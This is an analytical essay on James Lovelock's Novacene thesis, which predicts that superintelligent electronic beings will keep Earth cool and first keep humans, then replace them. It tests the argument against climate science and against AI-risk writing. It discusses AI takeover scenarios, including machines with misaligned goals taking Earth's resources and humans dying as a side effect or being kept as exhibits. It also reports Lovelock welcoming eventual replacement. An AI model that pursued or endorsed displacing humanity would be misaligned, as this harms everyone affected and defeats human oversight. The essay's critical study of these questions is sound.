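# James Lovelock's Novacene thesis: electronic successors that keep Earth habitable

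## What Lovelock claimed and how the argument runs

The British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) set out the Novacene thesis in his book *Novacene*, published in July 2019, the month he turned 100. He predicted that electronic beings descended from today's artificial intelligence will soon surpass humans. He argued that these beings will need a cool planet as much as humans do, and that living things keep the planet cool, so they will look after organic life, including humans, rather than wipe humanity out. "Novacene" is his name for the age in which they are the leading intelligence on Earth, which follows the Anthropocene, the age of human power over the planet.

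Lovelock trained as a chemist and did most of his work outside universities. In 1957 he invented the electron capture detector, which can detect minute traces of pesticides and other pollutants in air. A few years later NASA asked him to help look for life on Mars. The London Review of Books' *A Rough Ride to the Future* relates that he said nobody had to go there to find out. Living things push the gases of an atmosphere out of chemical equilibrium, telescopes can measure those gases from Earth, and the Martian atmosphere looked like that of a dead planet.

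From there he arrived at the Gaia hypothesis that life and its surroundings form one self-regulating system that keeps the Earth habitable. He developed it in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. His main evidence was the Earth's temperature. By Lovelock's figures, the Sun's output has risen by 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, enough to heat the surface to 50 °C and sterilise the planet, but the Earth has stayed mild. His explanation was that life draws carbon dioxide out of the air. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a London Review of Books essay on *Novacene*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which living things significantly influence air and temperature, from a strong form, in which they manipulate their surroundings for the sake of life. The Novacene argument requires living things to cool the planet by a wide margin, but they need not do so for the sake of life.

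*Novacene* is a difficult book to take an argument from. Lovelock's 55,000-word draft baffled his publisher and then went to the journalist Bryan Appleyard, an old friend. Appleyard writes in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that he spent three months shortening, clarifying and reorganising the text and adding some poetry, so the order of the published book is partly his work. The book also has no citations, so readers often cannot trace a figure to its source. In an interview with Powell (2019), *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock said frankly that he wrote the book because he needed the money and wondered where the idea of a self-regulating planet would lead.

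### Three uses of sunlight

Lovelock divided the history of life into three stages according to how living things use sunlight. In the first, photosynthetic organisms turned the Sun's energy into chemical energy and released oxygen as waste. The second began in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of flooded coal mines. Coal stores energy from ancient sunlight, and an engine that burned coal to reach more coal let humans use that energy on a planetary scale. Lovelock dated the Anthropocene from that engine. In the third stage, the Novacene, electronic beings turn solar energy into information. This stage fits the scheme only loosely, since he expected nuclear power to fuel much of the development.

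Lovelock uses the three stages to present the arrival of thinking machines as one more step in the evolution of the planet, with humans as parents or midwives. He thought electronic life could never start by itself, because nature does not supply parts such as ultrafine wires of pure metal. The machines would therefore have organic ancestors, but that gives them no reason to preserve those ancestors, so he needed a separate argument that they would.

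Lovelock called the new beings "cyborgs". In *Novacene* he used the word for an organism as self-sufficient as a human but made wholly of engineered materials, and of any size from a microbe to an elephant. He took this to be what Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline meant when they coined the term in 1960, though most people now use it for something part flesh and part machine. Appleyard reported in a 2019 newspaper profile that Lovelock disliked the word "machine" and preferred "cyborg" because the new beings would be products of Darwinian evolution. The book is less consistent, because it also predicts that natural selection will give way to a much faster "intentional selection", in which cyborgs redesign themselves and correct errors as soon as they find them.

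Lovelock believed the new age had already begun, and his evidence was two game-playing programs from DeepMind. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional player of the board game go, having learned partly from human input and partly by teaching itself. AlphaZero followed in 2017. It learned without human input by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Lovelock was particularly struck that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while the best conventional program searched 70 million. He concluded that AlphaZero worked by a kind of intuition rather than brute force.

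Lovelock thought AlphaZero had crossed two thresholds at once, autonomy and superhuman ability. Its superhuman ability is beyond dispute, but its autonomy was more modest than he made it sound, because DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules, the learning method and the goal of winning. He called this close to absolute autonomy, though he also wrote that the life to come would go far beyond it. He also gave more than one starting point for the transition. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) quotes him as writing in the book that the "crucial step" was the need to use computers to design and make themselves. But he told Appleyard that the Anthropocene began to end with Guglielmo Marconi's radio signals across the Atlantic in 1901.

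### The argument, step by step

Lovelock did not number his premises. The core of the case fits into a single paragraph of the book, and with the surrounding pages it comes to this:

1. Machines will design and improve themselves, and will far outthink humans.
2. The Sun is slowly brightening, so the Earth will overheat unless something goes on cooling it.
3. On an ocean planet, organic and electronic life share an upper temperature limit close to 50 °C.
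4. Organic life is the available means of keeping the planet below that limit.
5. The machines will understand this and act in their own interest.
6. So they will protect organic life, and keep humans as collaborators.

Lovelock did offer an argument for self-improving machines, by extrapolation from existing technology. Besides AlphaZero, he pointed to the processor in a mobile phone, which no craftsman could make by hand, as a sign that devices already design themselves to a significant extent. He also relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and expected the time needed for big steps to shrink from years to months to seconds. He gave no argument for this acceleration, which does not follow from a steady doubling time.

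The safest premise in Lovelock's argument is that the Sun is getting brighter, which astronomers accept. As the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, its core grows hotter and its output rises. Lovelock estimated that organic life on Earth has several hundred million years left, barring a planetary catastrophe.

Lovelock argued hardest for the temperature limit of 50 °C, which he based on what heat would do to the planet. Electronic life itself, he wrote, might in principle stand 200 °C. *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, describes how the planet would overheat. If the ocean surface warms to around 40 °C, water vapour traps enough heat to evaporate more water, which traps more heat. Once the Earth's average temperature passes about 47 °C, the process becomes irreversible and ends in a state like that of Venus. On the way there, the oceans could turn into supercritical steam, which is neither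 liquid nor gas, dissolves rock and would be uninhabitable even for silicon-based intelligence.

Lovelock's evidence for the organic side of the limit came from experiments on himself. In the 1940s he and a colleague, Owen Lidwell, needed to know the temperature at which heat destroys skin cells, and they burned themselves to avoid burning rabbits. A copper rod caused a first-degree burn in one minute at 50 °C and in one second at 60 °C, but below 50 °C it had no effect in five minutes. Lovelock attributed the coincidence of the two limits to "remarkable chance", though they are different kinds of limit, one for living cells and the other for the stability of a whole climate.

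This premise was also new. Lovelock had already imagined electronic life in his 2014 book *A Rough Ride to the Future*. According to The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014), he held then that a hotter world would suit electronic life better, and that people could "relax" about climate change. Five years later he wrote that the heat would kill machines too. The reassuring part of his thesis depends on this reversal, because it gives humans and machines a common interest.

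Lovelock changed his mind because he worried about an accident on top of the warming. The Earth's average temperature is about 15 °C, and he conceded that the entire surface is very unlikely to reach anything like 47 °C in the imaginable future. He even thought the living system could probably withstand a rise of 5 or 10 degrees. But an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might disable the organisms that remove carbon dioxide, and an old planet under a brighter Sun has less room for error than a young one. So he wanted the Earth kept as cool as possible, as a margin of safety.

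The next step is that organic life is the means of cooling, and Lovelock argued for only half of it. He gave examples to show that organic life removes carbon dioxide. Chalk cliffs consist of the shells of tiny sea creatures, and the carbon in them and in the world's limestone would otherwise be in the air. Daisyworld, a computer model he built with Andrew Watson in 1983, was meant to show how such regulation could arise without purpose. But he gave no argument that machines would have to use this method. *Novacene* calls organic life "the available mechanism", which is weaker than calling it the only one, and Lovelock knew of others. He told an interviewer in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that the machines might put up mirrors to reduce the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and *Novacene* places such projects well within their capacity. Appleyard's newspaper profile contains a stronger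 claim, that silicon life alone could not maintain Gaia. The thesis needs something close to that claim, which Lovelock asserted without supporting it.

Lovelock also asserted rather than showed that the machines will work all this out and act on it. He wrote that self-interest will oblige them to help humans "keep the planet cool", and that they will realise organic life is the way to do it. He thought no human rules would be necessary. He considered war between humans and machines highly unlikely because it would be against the machines' interest, and he did not discuss machines with other goals or machines in conflict with one another.

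The argument is weakest at its last step, the claim that the machines would keep humans. If they protect organic life, they have a reason to keep forests and plankton, which remove carbon dioxide, but humans, by Lovelock's own account, are currently heating the planet. He told BBC Science Focus that humans serve Gaia more through intelligence than through metabolism. But his argument starts from machines that outthink humans by a factor of thousands, so they would not be short of intelligence. He told Appleyard that people would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do", but did not say what those things were. In the book he suggested that humans might entertain the machines, as flowers and pets entertain humans. That may be a reason to keep some people, but it is unrelated to the planet's temperature.

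### How fast the machines would think

Lovelock's best-known number is his estimate that cyborgs will think 10,000 times faster than humans. He wrote that they could in theory be a million times faster, but he thought this improbable in practice. In the BBC Science Focus interview, he based the estimate on signals travelling about 10,000 times more slowly along nerve cells than along copper wire. That understates the difference. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and a wire carries them at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the ratio is a million or more, which probably explains his theoretical maximum. He also liked 10,000 because he put the gap in speed between animals and plants at about the same figure, so humans would seem about as slow to cyborgs as plants do to humans.

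Lovelock's illustration does not match his ratio of 10,000 to one. He wrote that a flight to Australia would be 10,000 times more boring for a cyborg than for a human and would seem to take about 3,000 years. But the flight takes about a day, and 10,000 days is only 27 years. It would seem to take 3,000 years at a ratio of about a million to one (a million days is about 2,740 years), which he had just set aside.

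The argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, since the machines only have to be much quicker than people, but the slip is a reason to be careful with the book's other numbers. The speed claim also has a consequence that Lovelock noticed but did not follow up. If machines live 10,000 times faster than people, 100 million years of slow solar heating would seem like a trillion years to them. Lovelock admitted to Powell that they might not worry about a future so distant. In that case the brightening Sun, which drives the whole argument, gives them little motive to act. The risk of an asteroid impact or an eruption on a warm planet gives them a stronger motive, because either could happen at any time.

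### Cooperation first, replacement later

Lovelock predicted that humans and machines would be partners in cooling the planet, but only for a time. Penguin Random House's *Novacene*, the publisher's summary, describes only the partnership. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), another extract from the book, Lovelock wrote that the machines will need humans and the rest of organic life "initially at least". He asked how people and organic Gaia might enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. At the end of the extract, he wrote that the new epoch will mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life.

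Lovelock did not expect humans and cyborgs to be equals, even while they cooperated. He compared humans to plants and to dogs, and thought cyborg scientists might exhibit collections of live people, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He found this less alarming than most readers will. When interviewers raised this, Lovelock, a keen gardener, replied that people like plants and take their children to see them.

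The interests of humans and cyborgs later diverge. Cyborgs have no use for oxygen, which Lovelock called a nuisance to them, and the Earth has too much water for their comfort. He wrote that they may leave for Mars, although he told BBC Science Focus that nowhere in the Solar System would be better than the Earth. They may also stay and rebuild the planet. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, an Earth Day article, cites his suggestion that electronic light collectors could replace photosynthesis, which would lower the oxygen in the air. Powell describes the result as a world of photovoltaic plants under a brown sky, lethal to humans. The planet would go on regulating itself, but for the benefit of its new inhabitants. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he did not imagine that cyborgs would grieve for humans any more than humans mourn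 their own ancestor species.

Lovelock predicted that the machines would cooperate with organic life in the short term and replace it in the long term. Both predictions follow from the same reasoning. The machines have reason to protect organic life only while it is their best means of keeping cool, and they lose that reason once they build something better. Lovelock still welcomed this outcome. He thought humans were probably the only beings able to understand the universe, but he cared more about that understanding continuing than about humans being the ones to continue it.

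Lovelock never said when the first period would give way to the second. Powell reports that Lovelock thought the Novacene could last about a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth unbearable even for synthetic life, while Appleyard reports that Lovelock expected it to last about a century.

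## Evidence from Earth science: does the planet need life to stay cool?

Lovelock thought machines would keep organic life because he expected the Earth to overheat without it. Nobody can test this by experiment, because there is only one Earth and it has had life for most of its history. Earth scientists instead rely on models, the record in old rocks, and rough estimates of how living things affect rock, air and cloud today.

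### Daisyworld

Lovelock and Watson built the Daisyworld model to answer critics, including Richard Dawkins, who objected that organisms could regulate a planet only by planning ahead. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) describes an imaginary planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and two kinds of plant, black and white daisies. Both grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing below 5 °C and above 40 °C. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, and white daisies reflect more.

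A planet warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, so its temperature follows from one equation:

solar input × (1 − albedo) = σT⁴

Albedo is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in metric units. Watson and Lovelock set the solar input at 917 watts per square metre and the albedo of bare ground at 0.5. If the sun brightens by 20 per cent, the input rises to 1,100 watts, bare ground absorbs half of it, and a lifeless planet has a temperature near 41 °C. If white daisies, with an albedo of 0.75, then cover 43 per cent of the ground, the planet's albedo rises to about 0.61, it absorbs 432 watts instead of 550, and its temperature falls to 22.5 °C.

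White daisies are cooler than the ground around them, so on a hot planet they do better than black ones and spread. As they spread, the planet cools, which gradually removes their advantage. When the equations include growth and death, the planet under the brighter sun settles at 20 °C, with about 58 per cent white daisies and 10 per cent black. Under normal sunlight it settles at about 22 °C, so the inhabited planet gets slightly cooler as its sun gets brighter. Watson and Lovelock proved that this cooling must happen while both kinds of daisy survive.

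Daisyworld therefore answers the objection about planning. It is not evidence that the Earth works this way, and Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not trying to model the Earth. The result also depends on the model's setup. Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, traced much of the stability to the formula for heat transfer between patches of ground, and found that daisies which adapt to the prevailing temperature no longer hold it steady. Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, gave the daisies a limited ability to adapt. Life then survived over more than twice the range of sunlight but did far less to steady the planet. The original daisies cut temperature swings to roughly a fifth of those on a lifeless planet, and the adapting ones only to about 70 per cent.

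Lenton and Lovelock also measured how the regulation fails, which bears on Lovelock's fear of an asteroid strike on an ageing planet. In their version of Daisyworld, the white daisies collapse at about 1.5 times normal sunlight and cannot return until sunlight falls to about 1.16 times normal. The daisies become more vulnerable well before the collapse. If half of them die on a cool Daisyworld, the temperature recovers within a few generations, but at 1.35 times normal sunlight the same loss is fatal. This is the best support in the model for Lovelock's view that a planet under a brighter Sun is less able to withstand shocks, though the model doesn't show whether the Earth has a similar threshold.

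### A thermostat made of rock

On the real Earth, carbon dioxide has mattered more over geological time than the colour of plants. The main process that removes it is silicate weathering, in which carbon dioxide dissolves in rainwater to form a weak acid that reacts with silicate rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they end up as calcium carbonate on the seabed. Moving plates drag some of that carbonate into the mantle, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air.

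The reaction runs faster in a warm climate, so a hot planet loses carbon dioxide and cools, while on a cold planet the gas builds up. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, put the timescale at about half a million years. This process doesn't require life. Sea creatures now make most of the calcium carbonate, but without them it would still settle out once seawater held enough of the ingredients.

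Plants and soil microbes speed up the process by helping to break down rock. A planet without life would still have a thermostat, but at a higher setting, and it could hold the temperature steady at a level too hot to be habitable. The Novacene argument depends on how much higher the setting would be.

Lenton and Lovelock estimated that without two of life's cooling effects, Earth would be 25 to 60 °C warmer, with an average temperature of 40 to 75 °C, which fits the argument very well. They cited estimates that life has cut carbon dioxide by a factor of 10 to 1,000 by increasing weathering, cooling the planet by 15 to 45 °C. They attributed another 10 to 15 °C of cooling to a sulphur gas that marine organisms release, which helps clouds form. They cautioned that adding the two effects together may not be accurate, because weathering without life would counteract the warming to some degree.

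In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere, starting 50 million years after the planet formed, with carbon dioxide and water vapour as the only greenhouse gases. Over 4.5 billion years, the Sun brightened from about 70 per cent of its present output to 100 per cent, but the average surface temperature stayed between 285 and 297 K, or about 12 to 24 °C. It ended just under 14 °C, the temperature of pre-industrial Earth. Lovelock reckoned that a smaller rise in sunlight would take a planet without Gaia to 50 °C and then into a runaway greenhouse.

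The final temperature is much weaker evidence than it looks. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues adjusted the model's clouds until the temperature matched the Earth's, which left clouds over 8 per cent of the planet, compared with about 67 per cent in reality. They also took their weathering rates from the living Earth, so their lifeless planet still includes some of the effect of plants and microbes. They had little choice, since no lifeless ground exists for comparison and field estimates of life's effect on weathering differ almost a hundredfold. The model shows that rock and volcanoes can keep a planet's temperature steady for billions of years, but not that the Earth would stay at 14 °C if all its organisms died.

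The same paper also bears on the weak and strong forms of the Gaia hypothesis. Following a 1989 critique by James Kirchner, it uses "strong" for the view that life is the main thing that stabilises the planet, whether or not it does so on purpose. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues count their result against strong Gaia and leave weak Gaia open. Few scientists now dispute that life has a large influence. *Daisyworld*, a 2008 review of the model's literature by Wood, Ackland and colleagues, called the idea that organisms can have major effects on climate "no longer controversial". But the Novacene argument depends on the size of the effect, and the available estimates run from almost nothing to 60 °C.

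Timing is also a problem for Lovelock's argument. If the forests and plankton died tomorrow, their decay would release carbon fairly quickly, but the resulting slowdown in rock weathering would take hundreds of thousands of years to have its full effect. Machines that think 10,000 times faster than people would have plenty of time to find another way to keep the planet cool.

### Did the Earth regulate itself, or get lucky?

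Lovelock's other evidence was the long record of mild temperatures. According to the London Review of Books, Watson, his partner on Daisyworld, later came to think that complex life would never have evolved on Earth if the climate had not stayed stable for so long. Observers can exist only on a planet that has stayed habitable, so they would see a stable past whether or not life had produced it. If Watson is right, 3.5 billion years of mild climate do not guarantee that life will keep the planet cool in future.

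Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, tried to separate luck from regulation. They ran an abstract ecosystem 1,000 times, giving each species a random warming or cooling effect, and set the background temperature above the level the species preferred. If only luck were involved, average conditions would improve only because the badly placed worlds died out. Only about 9 per cent of runs died out, against 3 per cent at the ideal temperature, and many of the surviving ecosystems switched from warming their environment to cooling it. Ecosystems that overheated tended to collapse and be replaced by ones that did not. Life in this model therefore tends towards regulation, but through repeated collapses that would harm anyone alive at the time.

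An earlier model, ExoGaia, gave a similar result. In *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) simulated microbes that alter their planets' atmospheres. More than 70 per cent of the planets would have been too hot without life, and under suitable conditions the microbes usually kept them habitable. But to isolate the effect of the microbes, they deliberately left out temperature-dependent weathering, which can also regulate a planet's temperature. Their model therefore cannot show that life is needed on a planet where such weathering occurs.

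### Is 47 °C the limit?

Lovelock put the point of no return at 47 °C in one chapter of *Novacene* and about 50 °C in another. He also suggested that an average of 30 °C might be a tipping point, with melting ice caps and methane from thawing ground adding to the heat, though he admitted nobody knows.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model allows a check on these figures. They ran it 29 times under different amounts of sunlight and carbon dioxide, each time until the climate settled. With carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million, close to today's level, the results were:

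| Sunlight compared with today | Roughly when the Sun will supply it | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | now | 15 °C |
| 1.091 | in 1 billion years | 28 °C |
| 1.143 | in 1.5 billion years | 36 °C |
| 1.2 | in 2 billion years | 75 °C |

The model planet passes 30 °C without tipping. These runs hold methane fixed, however, so they do not test Lovelock's worry about methane. He was right that warming can suddenly steepen. The first 14 per cent of extra sunlight adds about 21 °C, and the next 6 percentage points add 39 °C. His figure of 47 °C falls within that steeper stretch. But the planet settles at 75 °C, where only microbes do well, rather than running away to a state like that of Venus.

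A planet that hot may still lose its oceans. Water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks it apart, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Even among three-dimensional models, estimates of when this will happen to the Earth range from 1.1 to 2.19 billion years from now. The danger Lovelock described is real, but these results don't show that 47 °C is the point of no return.

For organic life, 50 °C was a reasonable choice, because studies of the biosphere's future have also traditionally used it as the limit for plants. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) raised the limit to 338 K, or 65 °C. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) traces the higher number to one species, a grass that, with the help of a fungus, grows in ground heated by hot springs. One species is weak evidence for what a whole biosphere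 could tolerate, and a planet at 65 °C would be too hot for mammals.

Electronics can tolerate far more heat. Ordinary processors slow down or shut off when the chip reaches about 100 °C, so air at 75 °C would make them hard to cool. But NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for weeks at about 460 °C, the surface temperature of Venus. Heat also raises the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is proportional to absolute temperature and about a fifth higher at 75 °C than at 15 °C. Machines would therefore have a reason to prefer a cool planet, but one too hot for people could still suit them. The claim that people and machines share a limit near 50 °C therefore depends on the runaway greenhouse argument.

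### How long the biosphere has left

Current estimates are longer than Lovelock's "several hundred million years". He began this line of estimates in 1982, when he and Michael Whitfield calculated that plants had 100 million years left. Their reasoning, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf recount it, was that a brighter Sun speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide until most plants starve. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the figure to 900 million years, because maize and many grasses can live on much less carbon dioxide.

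Graham and colleagues argued that heat, rather than a shortage of carbon dioxide, will kill the land plants between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years from now. Recent data suggest that rock weathering responds only weakly to temperature. As carbon dioxide runs short, plants also break down less rock, so more of the gas stays in the air. In this model, that prolongs the plants' survival but lets the planet get warmer, which weakens the case for keeping living things as a cooling system.

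Haqq-Misra and Wolf modelled the two extremes of how strongly weathering could respond to heat. If the response is strong, the Earth stays at 15 °C, but carbon dioxide falls below the usual limit for plants in 1.35 billion years. If some plants can survive on a tenth as much, they have 1.84 billion years. If the response is weak, the Earth becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf do not claim that their model is the truth. Still, the brightening Sun is a much less urgent problem than Lovelock supposed.

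### Cooling without life

The mirrors that Lovelock suggested to BBC Science Focus are the simplest alternative to organic life. The Sun will brighten by only about 0.8 per cent over the next 100 million years. To cancel that, machines would have to block the same share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would take a shade of roughly a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt. That averages about one hectare of new shade a year, plus repairs. Machines could also crush silicate rock, which would speed up weathering by exposing more of the rock to rainwater.

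The best case for keeping organic life is that it is already there. Forests and plankton run on sunlight, repair themselves and need no factory, whereas a neglected sunshade would eventually fail. A cautious engineer might keep organic life as a useful backup to a sunshade, but Lovelock's argument requires it to be necessary for keeping the planet cool.

Machines might also heat the planet. Almost all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the planet absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, waste heat would reach a fifth of the absorbed sunlight in about 700 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would take about 360. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model reaches 75 °C with a fifth more sunlight. The comparison is rough, since heat released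 at the ground does not act exactly like sunlight. It also applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy, because a solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But Lovelock expected nuclear power to fuel much of the machines' development.

Plants could not offset that much heat by removing carbon dioxide from the air. To keep the model Earth at 15 °C under a fifth more sunlight, carbon dioxide would have to fall to 0.45 parts per million, and even maize needs about 10 to grow. A growing machine economy would therefore have to limit its energy use, shade the planet or move some of its work elsewhere.

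Moving into orbit would deal with the machines' waste heat, because a satellite radiates it straight into space. A radiator at 27 °C sheds about 460 watts per square metre from each face, according to the same equation used in Daisyworld. Sunlight is also stronger above the atmosphere than on the ground, and in some orbits it is almost continuous. But machines in orbit would have to cope with radiation and difficult repairs, and at first they would depend on factories on Earth. During that time, they would need the ground to stay cool enough for those factories, but not necessarily for forests.

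## Evidence about AI: would self-interest lead machines to keep humans?

Even if Lovelock was right that future machines will need a cool Earth, and they know it, self-interest would lead them to keep humans only if three more things are true. The machines must need organic life to keep the planet cool, they must need something like the present biosphere rather than a few useful species, and humans must be among the parts they need. Lovelock tended to treat these as a single claim because he saw Gaia as one system that included humans.

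### From a cool planet to humans

Machines that could cool Earth with mirrors would need organic life for that job only if it took fewer resources or worked more reliably. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that plants have to stay because something must turn sunlight into "energy and food". Animals need plants for this, but machines do not eat, and solar panels can supply their electricity. He also pointed out to Appleyard that on a hot day a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof, because the tree evaporates water. But evaporation mostly moves heat from the ground into the air, so it cools the area around the tree far more than the planet as a whole.

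The journalist Tom Chivers, reviewing *Novacene* for UnHerd, doubted that machines as powerful as Lovelock's would need to keep the Earth in any recognisable form. He asked what would stop them from removing the warm atmosphere or turning the whole planet into memory banks and processors. Removing the atmosphere would take at least as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 60 years. That is far beyond any machine now foreseeable, but Lovelock's argument covers hundreds of millions of years.

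If the machines did need organic life, they would probably need a lot of it. In Nautilus' *Gaia's Got a Fever* (2025), an extract from the book, Lovelock explains that life on land depends on sulphur, selenium and iodine that organisms at the ocean surface release as gases. The machines therefore could not keep the forests and let the sea die. But they could favour fast-growing trees and chalk-forming plankton, keep whatever supports them, and dispense with the rest, including many animals, much as farmers do.

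If machines keep the biosphere because it helps stabilize the climate, humans are the hardest part of it to justify. Plants and plankton were removing carbon dioxide long before humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, and humans are now adding it. By Lovelock's figures, the air held 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide 18,000 years ago and 400 when he wrote, and fossil fuels caused about half of the rise. When Powell suggested to him that humans were not keeping the planet stable, he agreed and added that there were too many of them. Machines could solve this without hurting anyone if they supplied clean energy, but that would only make humans harmless to the climate rather than useful to it.

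Humans could also survive the destruction of the biosphere. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines an AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive. It might boil the oceans during industrial growth and house the survivors in a shelter.

### What humans could offer

Lovelock's reply was that humans serve Gaia through their intelligence. This is plausible for an early period. The first capable machines will depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and repair power lines, and a machine that killed its suppliers would soon stop working. It is much harder to see what humans would add once machines run their own factories and think thousands of times faster than people.

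Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that human help now makes a chess program play worse, though the pair still plays better than a human alone. They also consider whether humans might be worth keeping for their different point of view, but argue that a superintelligence could get more variety, for less energy, by designing a range of artificial minds.

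Economics offers a better argument that humans would be useful to machines. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

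Humans might hope to benefit from trade as Sylvania does. But the law only compares trading with not trading, and Freedonia may be able to take Sylvania's land instead. The law also assumes that both populations survive whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many horses' work no longer paid for their hay.

Usefulness gives machines only an instrumental reason to keep humans, one that depends on some other goal. That reason lasts while what humans provide is worth more to the machines than the resources needed to keep them, and nothing else can provide it using fewer resources. Either condition can fail even if the machines aren't hostile. Usefulness also doesn't set a minimum for how many humans the machines keep or how well those humans live.

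*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses the example of bees and humans to show that great inequality does not rule out cooperation. People look after bees, but they also house them in hives of human design, take their honey and replace queens that lay poorly. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* describes a case similar to Lovelock's, made by the writer Gregory Stock, that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful. That may well be true at first, but being useful would make humans' position no more permanent than that of bees.

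### Machines with other goals

Lovelock assumed that machines would care about their own survival and little else that could conflict with it. Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. In their argument, as summarised in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will aim at. Training for success tends to produce systems that pursue goals, as a chess engine protects its queen. But those goals may not be the ones the trainers intended, just as evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction and they ended up craving ice cream.

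Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and humans occupy a planet full of both. A superintelligence that did not care about humans would use those resources for something else. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that in that case people "tend to die as a side effect". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also rejects Lovelock's suggestion that humans might survive as entertainment. Huntington's (2026) review quotes the book's claim that "we don't make good pets".

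Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to Lovelock's case in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, where they discuss an AI that wants to preserve nature. They think such an AI is unlikely, and they don't find the possibility reassuring. Human conservationists rally to protect pandas but neglect the giant earwig, and many people would happily eliminate malarial mosquitoes. Given the technology, people might also alter botflies so that their larvae no longer eat living animals. An AI with a similar attitude to humans might keep an altered version of us, without music or loneliness.

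*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* accepts that human survival is possible but considers it very unlikely. Kraus replies that nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, or whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in taking over. Engineers can also pause training, test a system and change it, which evolution never could. These are good objections to the prediction that everyone will die, but they do not help Lovelock, because the claim that humans would stop being useful depends only on his own premise that machines will be vastly more capable.

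Chivers thought the outcome would depend on how people build the machines. His main complaint was that Lovelock imagined AI with a human mind, including human cares and boredom. Lovelock's cyborg, for example, finds the flight to Australia tedious. Chivers also objected that if people treat the Novacene as inevitable, they give up responsibility for making it go well. But his own assumption that AIs will be computers that do what people tell them to do now looks too simple, because developers have found it hard to ensure even that.

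### How far ahead machines would look

Lovelock admitted to Powell that the brightening Sun may be too distant a threat to matter to machines that think 10,000 times faster than people. In an extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), Lovelock wrote that the time the Earth has left might seem "equivalent to infinity" to electronic life.

A machine that expected to live forever might still care about that threat, depending largely on how steeply it discounts the future. If it values a benefit 1 per cent less for each year it experiences while waiting, the value halves in about 70 of those years, or two and a half calendar days. Such a machine would not plan even a month ahead, so it would not prepare for the Sun's old age.

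Lovelock's other motive, resilience to asteroid strikes and eruptions, is more pressing, though some of his evidence for it is poor. He cited a steep rise in impacts over the past 290 million years and concluded that one is now three times more likely than in the time of the dinosaurs. But the dinosaurs appeared roughly 50 million years after that rise began. He also mentioned a rock about a kilometre wide that hit the South Pacific some 2 million years ago and left almost no sign of long-term damage to the biosphere. Still, a much worse event could happen next year, and a planet with some margin to absorb it would be safer.

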